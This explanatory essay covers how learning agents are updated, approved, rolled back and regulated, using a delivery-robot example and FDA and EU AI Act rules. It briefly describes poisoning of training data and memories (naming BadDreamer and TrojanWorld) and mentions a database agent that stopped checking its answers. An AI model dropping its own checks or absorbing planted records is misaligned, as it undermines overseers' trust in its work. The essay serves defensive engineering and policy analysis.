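Evidence from larger systems comes from reward models, which developers train on people's preferences and then use to score a language model's answers. A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model already trained on a large body of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families of language models and found systematic differences in the values they favoured. The differences appeared again in reward models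 trained for the study with identical data and settings but different starting models. The original language models already showed the same differences in the probabilities they gave to words.

So the same preference training can produce different goals in different networks. A developer who repeats that training on a new base model can't assume that the result will value the same things as the old model. But the experiment didn't directly test an ontological crisis, because it didn't follow one agent through a change in its world model. The starting models also differed in their leanings, not only in how they represented the world.

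The main reason for optimism is that networks trained on human text may keep human concepts from one version to the next. A reader commenting on *The Plan 2025 Update* quotes Wentworth's argument that if most minds trained in the same environment arrive at similar concepts, a network will probably have concepts for the things people want, and ordinary training might then be enough to make it pursue them. Wentworth gave this roughly a 10% chance of working, although he expected the part about shared concepts to hold. The reader objects even to that part, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them. A network could then learn what temperature is and still misunderstand what people value.

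A goal written in ordinary language, such as "never push a door quickly when somebody may be behind it", has the practical advantage of keeping the same wording when developers replace the network that reads it. As with one of Hibbard's specifications, the new network has to match the goal to its own concepts. Networks trained on human text are probably good at this in familiar cases. They are more likely to differ in less familiar ones, such as whether "somebody" includes a guide dog. Asking the new network how it interprets the goal is only a partial check, because it is hard to elicit what any model knows.

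Developers can also teach the goal again instead of translating it. A Dreamer agent's replay buffer contains the rewards from past episodes, so a new reward head can learn from them after the model changes. This requires no map between the old codes and the new ones. However, past rewards determine the goal only for situations like those in the buffer. If every recorded collision involved a standing adult, and the new model represents a child sitting on the floor quite differently from a standing adult, the recorded rewards do not show whether the penalty applies to the child.

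In the robot's case, the engineers could keep the old model running solely to calculate the penalty. They would use the new model to predict the robot's movements and the old one to determine whether a person was behind the door. The robot would be no worse at recognising people than before, but the engineers could not fully retire the old model until they found a reliable counterpart for "person" in the new one.

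## How is an updated model approved, and a bad one withdrawn?

Most updates are smaller than a change of variables and attract less attention. But even a small update can make earlier test results irrelevant, because a different version passed the tests.

In the delivery robot's model, a person who has gone through a door has a 50% chance of moving on in any ten seconds, so the robot avoids the short corridor for about 50 seconds after someone has gone through. One night the robot retrains on records made mostly at lunchtime, when people hurry, and the figure rises to 80%. The robot now waits only about 21 seconds. Outside lunchtime, there is still a 23% chance that the person is behind the door at that point, and the risk of hitting someone is 0.07, seven times the robot's limit. The robot's 3,000 earlier trips without a collision are weak evidence that the new model is safe, because the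 robot made them with the old figure.

A system's test results can also become out of date when the system itself hasn't changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper on the European Union's main AI law, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One system scores how risky an operation will be for each patient, and another, which monitors patients on the ward, sets its alarm thresholds partly by that score. The first vendor then retrains its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the ward system was tested, so its alarms may become less reliable.

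### A procedure for updates

A sound procedure starts with a record of each version's parent version, its training data, the tests it passed and who approved it. Engineers also mark which data came from real trips and which came from a model. Stanford Law School recommends a time-stamped log that links what the system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took to the model and simulator versions in use. After a collision, investigators could use such a log to find out which version was driving.

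Engineers then test the updated model on old hazards as well as new skills. The EU's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect, as Schnurr explains. That is sensible for a simple change, such as a new handle on a kettle, but engineers can seldom tell in advance what an update to a neural network will leave unchanged. Training on one floor's doors, for example, can worsen predictions about another's. Engineers also need to test the policy separately, because it can lose a skill that the world model still supports, as happened with Nijjer's grid-world agent.

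A simulator can help with retesting, but Wang and colleagues warn that its value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system being tested. A simulator trained on the same lunchtime records would predict that a 21-second wait is safe.

Frequent updates make it more likely that a bad version will eventually pass the tests. If one nightly version in 100 is dangerous and the tests catch 90% of those, a robot that updates every night has a 31% chance of installing at least one dangerous version within a year.

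Next, the new version runs in shadow, which means it receives the same observations as the old version and chooses actions, but only the old version controls the motors. Over 1,000 trips, the two might choose different corridors 15 times. An engineer who examined those trips would find that somebody had gone through the door 21 to 50 seconds earlier each time, which points to the faulty number. Shadow running puts nobody at extra risk, but it can't show the results of the new version's choices, such as whether the door would have hit someone on a trip where the old version took the long corridor.

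The new version therefore needs to guide the actions of real robots before full release, but only a few at first. The table compares a ten-day trial on one robot with an immediate release to the whole fleet, assuming a fleet of 100 robots that each make 30 trips a day.

| Risk of a hit per trip | Chance that the trial reveals it | Average hits in the trial | Average hits if all robots update at once |
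| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | Over 99% | 9 | 900 |
| 0.006 | 84% | 1.8 | 180 |
| 0.0006 | 16% | 0.18 | 18 |
| 0.00006 | 2% | 0.02 | 1.8 |

A staged release greatly reduces the harm from common faults but will usually miss rare ones. Recording near misses helps detect these. If the risk of a hit is 0.0006 and there are ten near misses for every hit, there is about an 84% chance that at least one near miss will occur in the trial.

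Developers of AI products already test new versions on some of their users. Schnurr describes comparisons in which a random group receives the new version's answers, and previews for selected customers. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear which of these practices count as real-world testing.

Monitoring continues after full release. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, treats maintenance as a separate stage because interfaces, tools and threats keep changing. It also distinguishes where a failure appears from where it was caused. The robot's near misses, for example, happen in the corridor but were caused by the choice of training records. Engineers should decide in advance which results will stop a release, because a near miss is easy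 to explain away when the new version is faster.

Finally, engineers keep an earlier version to return to, which has to include the model, the policy, the memory and the settings. Restoring one component alone can create an untested combination, which may fail as Nijjer's frozen policy did when its world model changed. The old version may also be out of date. If builders have since closed off the short corridor, it will plan routes through a wall. The robot therefore needs a fallback that depends on neither version, such as stopping and calling an engineer.

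### Corrupted data, feedback and memories

An update can go wrong because something has corrupted the material it learns from, by accident or through an attack.

| What is corrupted | An accident | An attack | How long the effect can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An observation | A reflection hides a person | Somebody interferes with a sensor | Until better observations correct the estimate |
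| A stored note | The agent records a guess as a fact | Somebody gets a false note into the memory | Until the agent or an engineer removes it |
| Training records | A faulty camera mislabels trips | Somebody inserts false records | As long as the records remain, and possibly longer in the weights |
| Feedback | A judge rewards convincing but wrong answers | Somebody gives dishonest ratings | Through every version trained on that feedback |
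| A simulator | It leaves out a danger | Somebody tampers with it | In every system that trained in it |

Rare dangers are the easiest part of a model to corrupt because the model has so few true records of them. If the robot has 1,000 records of the door, 900 of them of an open door, then adding 20 false reports of "locked" lowers its estimate that the door is open from 0.90 to 0.88, and it behaves as before. But the log may include only 20 trips on which the robot pushed the door while somebody stood behind it, and the door hit the person on six of them. Adding 20 false reports of a safe passage would halve the estimated probability of a hit from 0.3 to 0.15.

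Methods that prevent forgetting also keep false records. If the robot's buffer holds only its latest 1,000 trips, a false record disappears after another 1,000. With reservoir sampling, a false record that is in the buffer after 10,000 trips still has a 50% chance of being there after 20,000. Even after the record is gone, the network may retain what it learned from it.

An agent can also corrupt its own data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. The robot was in such a loop when it avoided the door after the building work. If a high-risk system keeps learning, the AI Act requires its developers to eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, they must also protect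 the system against manipulated training data and pre-trained components.

Wang and colleagues list published attacks at all six stages of their loop, including BadDreamer on training data and TrojanWorld on updates. They treat accidents and attacks separately because investigators need to know the cause. Cleaning a dirty lens fixes an accidental problem, but an attacker who still has access to the log can corrupt the next version too.

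A defence is stronger when it doesn't rely on the source that may be corrupt. For example, the Qwen Team added program checks to its AI judge, and EvoBelief requires independent support. However, the test of EvoBelief's requirement measured ordinary learning and involved no planted evidence. An attacker who can insert one false record may be able to insert several, so the support should come from a different source, such as a second sensor or a person.

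Limiting how much any one source can change the model also helps. If no single camera may supply more than 5% of the records about a danger, one faulty camera can't halve the estimate of that danger. But the model will also learn more slowly when one camera is the first to see a real change.

### What a rollback leaves behind

If engineers discover the lunchtime error the next morning, they can restore the old number and need to do little else. A bad model that has been in use for months is harder to remove because other things now depend on it.

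Engineers have to retrain or replace any policy that trained inside the bad model. Data that the model generated are harder to trace. Suppose the model wrongly predicted that the door never hits anyone, and another team mixed 1,800 encounters imagined by the model with 200 real ones that included 60 hits. A new model trained on the mixture would estimate the chance of a hit at 60/2,000 = 0.03, a tenth of the true figure. If each record has a source label, the team can delete the imagined encounters and recover the estimate of 0.3. Otherwise, it may not know that a retired model supplied most of its data.

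The restored version may also read notes that the bad one wrote, such as "nobody stands behind this door after six". Engineers should remove such conclusions but keep the observations from that period, because the bad version's trips really happened and any collisions among them are valuable evidence about a danger that is otherwise rare in the log.

Chen and colleagues note that an agent's mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer, and restoring an old model does not reverse any of these. Stanford Law School adds that certifications based on a flawed learned environment inherit its errors. If the owner approved three other robots because they did well in the bad simulator, the owner should review those approvals.

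The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the AI Act's definitions, defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that users already have. On this wording, a recall of the bad simulator would not by itself cover a policy that another company had trained in it. The company recalling the simulator would need a record of who had used it to warn other users.

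### Can a model unlearn something?

Retraining a network from scratch without corrupted data removes their influence, but this takes a lot of computation for a large network. Machine unlearning uses less computation by changing the trained model to behave as if it had never learned from those data.

Unlearning is exact when the model is a simple count. If ten of the robot's 60 records are false reports of an open door, an engineer can subtract them. The estimate changes from 54/60 to 44/50, which is what the robot would have learned without them. A neural network has no separate entry for each record, because every record affected many of the same weights. Engineers therefore have to approximate unlearning, for example by training the network to stop giving the unwanted answers.

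A network that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information, as O'Neill and colleagues found with invented facts. A policy that has lost a skill can also relearn it from the world model, as Nijjer's agent did. Those experiments concerned accidental forgetting, so they don't measure how well any unlearning method works. But they suggest that engineers can't rely on direct questions alone to check that a model has unlearned something.

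A better test is to measure how quickly the altered network relearns the removed knowledge. Engineers can train it on related examples and do the same with a network that was never trained on the unwanted data. If the altered network needs five examples and the other needs 200, the information was probably still there.

Removed knowledge can also return through ordinary updates. If engineers remove false records from the network but leave them in the replay buffer, the network will learn them again in the next night's training. The robot can sometimes also infer what deleted records revealed from the records that remain. It might forget every trip on which it found the door locked at night and still infer the porter's schedule from the other doors.

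How much of this matters depends on the purpose of the unlearning. If engineers want to correct a false estimate of danger, the robot only needs to behave as if it had the right estimate, and they can check that directly. If they want to protect a secret, unlearning fails when somebody could later recover traces of it, even if the robot never reveals them in normal use. In either case, unlearning creates a new version that needs its own tests. Schnurr lists unlearning among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks.

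### Two legal rules for systems that change

Regulators in the United States and the European Union both let developers have some changes assessed in advance. A medical device might recommend anaesthetic doses by predicting how a patient's blood pressure will respond, and retrain every night on data from new patients.

In the United States, the manufacturer could submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application for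 each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application, and that the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide which changes do.

In the EU, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the rules for such systems, after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with those rules or changes the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

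The table applies both rules to the dosing device.

| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly retraining, as described in advance | No new application | No new assessment |
| The same retraining, not described in advance | May need a new application | New assessment if it affects compliance |
| A new network design that nobody planned for | May need a new application | New assessment if it may affect compliance |
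| Use for a purpose outside the original assessment | Probably needs a new application | New assessment |

For an agent that updates itself daily, both systems therefore shift approval from each version to the process that produces the versions. The manufacturer would have to specify which data the device may learn from, which parts of the model may change, which tests each version must pass and what happens if a version fails. No regulator would examine each day's model before it advised on patients, so patients' safety would depend on the quality of the automatic tests.

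The permitted changes also need a fixed reference point. If each night's model may recommend doses up to 1% higher than the previous night's, doses could double in 70 nights without breaking the limit. Measuring the limit from the version in the original assessment would prevent this. Schnurr similarly reads the EU exception as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment.

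The two rules differ in who must check the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the EU's Article 43, medical devices follow the assessment procedure in medical device law, which can involve an outside body. But providers of many other high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, carry out the assessment themselves, so they could decide in advance, without an outsider's approval, which changes are acceptable.

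It is often unclear which changes are substantial. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and regularly retrains it on the past year's applications, which slightly changes its accuracy for different groups. In another, the vendor replaces the system's language model with a newer one. Either change might be substantial, depending partly on how much the original assessment covered, so providers have a reason to define that assessment broadly. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

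Schnurr wants the European Commission to publish criteria and lists of examples. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the guidelines are, although he alone is responsible for the paper's content.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the rule on substantial modifications unchanged. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old system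 unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

The delivery robot would probably fall under EU machinery law instead. The July regulation directs the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law defines substantial modification similarly, and Schnurr says this definition will apply from January 2027.

### Should a deployed model keep learning?

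The main argument for freezing a model is that evidence about it can accumulate. A robot that makes 30 trips a day needs 100 days to complete the 3,000 trips without a collision that would rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trip. If its model changes every night, each version makes only 30 trips, which can rule out a risk of about 1 in 10. Trips made with earlier versions are still informative if each update changes the robot's behaviour only slightly. That is a reasonable assumption for a model with a few parameters and known limits on how far they can move. It is less convincing for a large network, in which a small change to the weights can have a large effect in a rare situation.

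The main argument for letting the model keep learning after deployment is that the building keeps changing after the tests, for example when a nursery moves in behind the door. Freezing the model also leaves its known errors in place until the next release.

Test results are less useful if the environment changes before testing ends. If the building changes every month, a single robot can't finish its 100 days of trips before the early ones are outdated. A fleet of 100 robots with the same model could make the same 3,000 trips in a day, so it could test and replace versions much faster. But if the fleet shares every update, a bad version can reach 100 corridors at once.

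Developers can keep the network's weights fixed and let the agent learn through notes or rules instead. An engineer can then read what the agent has added and delete a single mistake. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent got most of the benefit of learning by keeping past attempts in its context, without any change to its weights.

But an agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, as happened with the database agent that stopped checking its answers, so engineers should include the memory in the version they approve. Inspecting the memory also has practical limits. If an agent writes 200 notes a day and each takes a minute to check, someone has to spend more than three hours a day reading them, and may still miss two notes that look harmless but are dangerous together.

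The robot's designers could instead let each part change at a rate that suits the harm it could do.

| Part of the robot | When it may change | What has to happen first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of whether the door is open now | At every observation | Nothing |
| Share of trips on which the door is open | Every night, within fixed limits | The new version passes automatic tests |
| A new rule that makes the robot more careful | At once | Nothing, but an engineer reviews it later |
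| A change that makes the robot less careful | After shadow running | An engineer approves it |
| The network's weights | A few times a year | Full retesting and a staged release |
| The speed limit at doors | Rarely | A new safety assessment |

This arrangement lets the robot adapt quickly to a locked door while keeping the protection for people behind it stable. Its weak point is that a change can be put in the wrong row. Raising the number for how quickly people move on, from 50% to 80%, makes the robot less careful, even though the number looks like an ordinary parameter. The automatic tests should check whether an update would send the robot through the door sooner after someone else has gone through, however small the change in the number.
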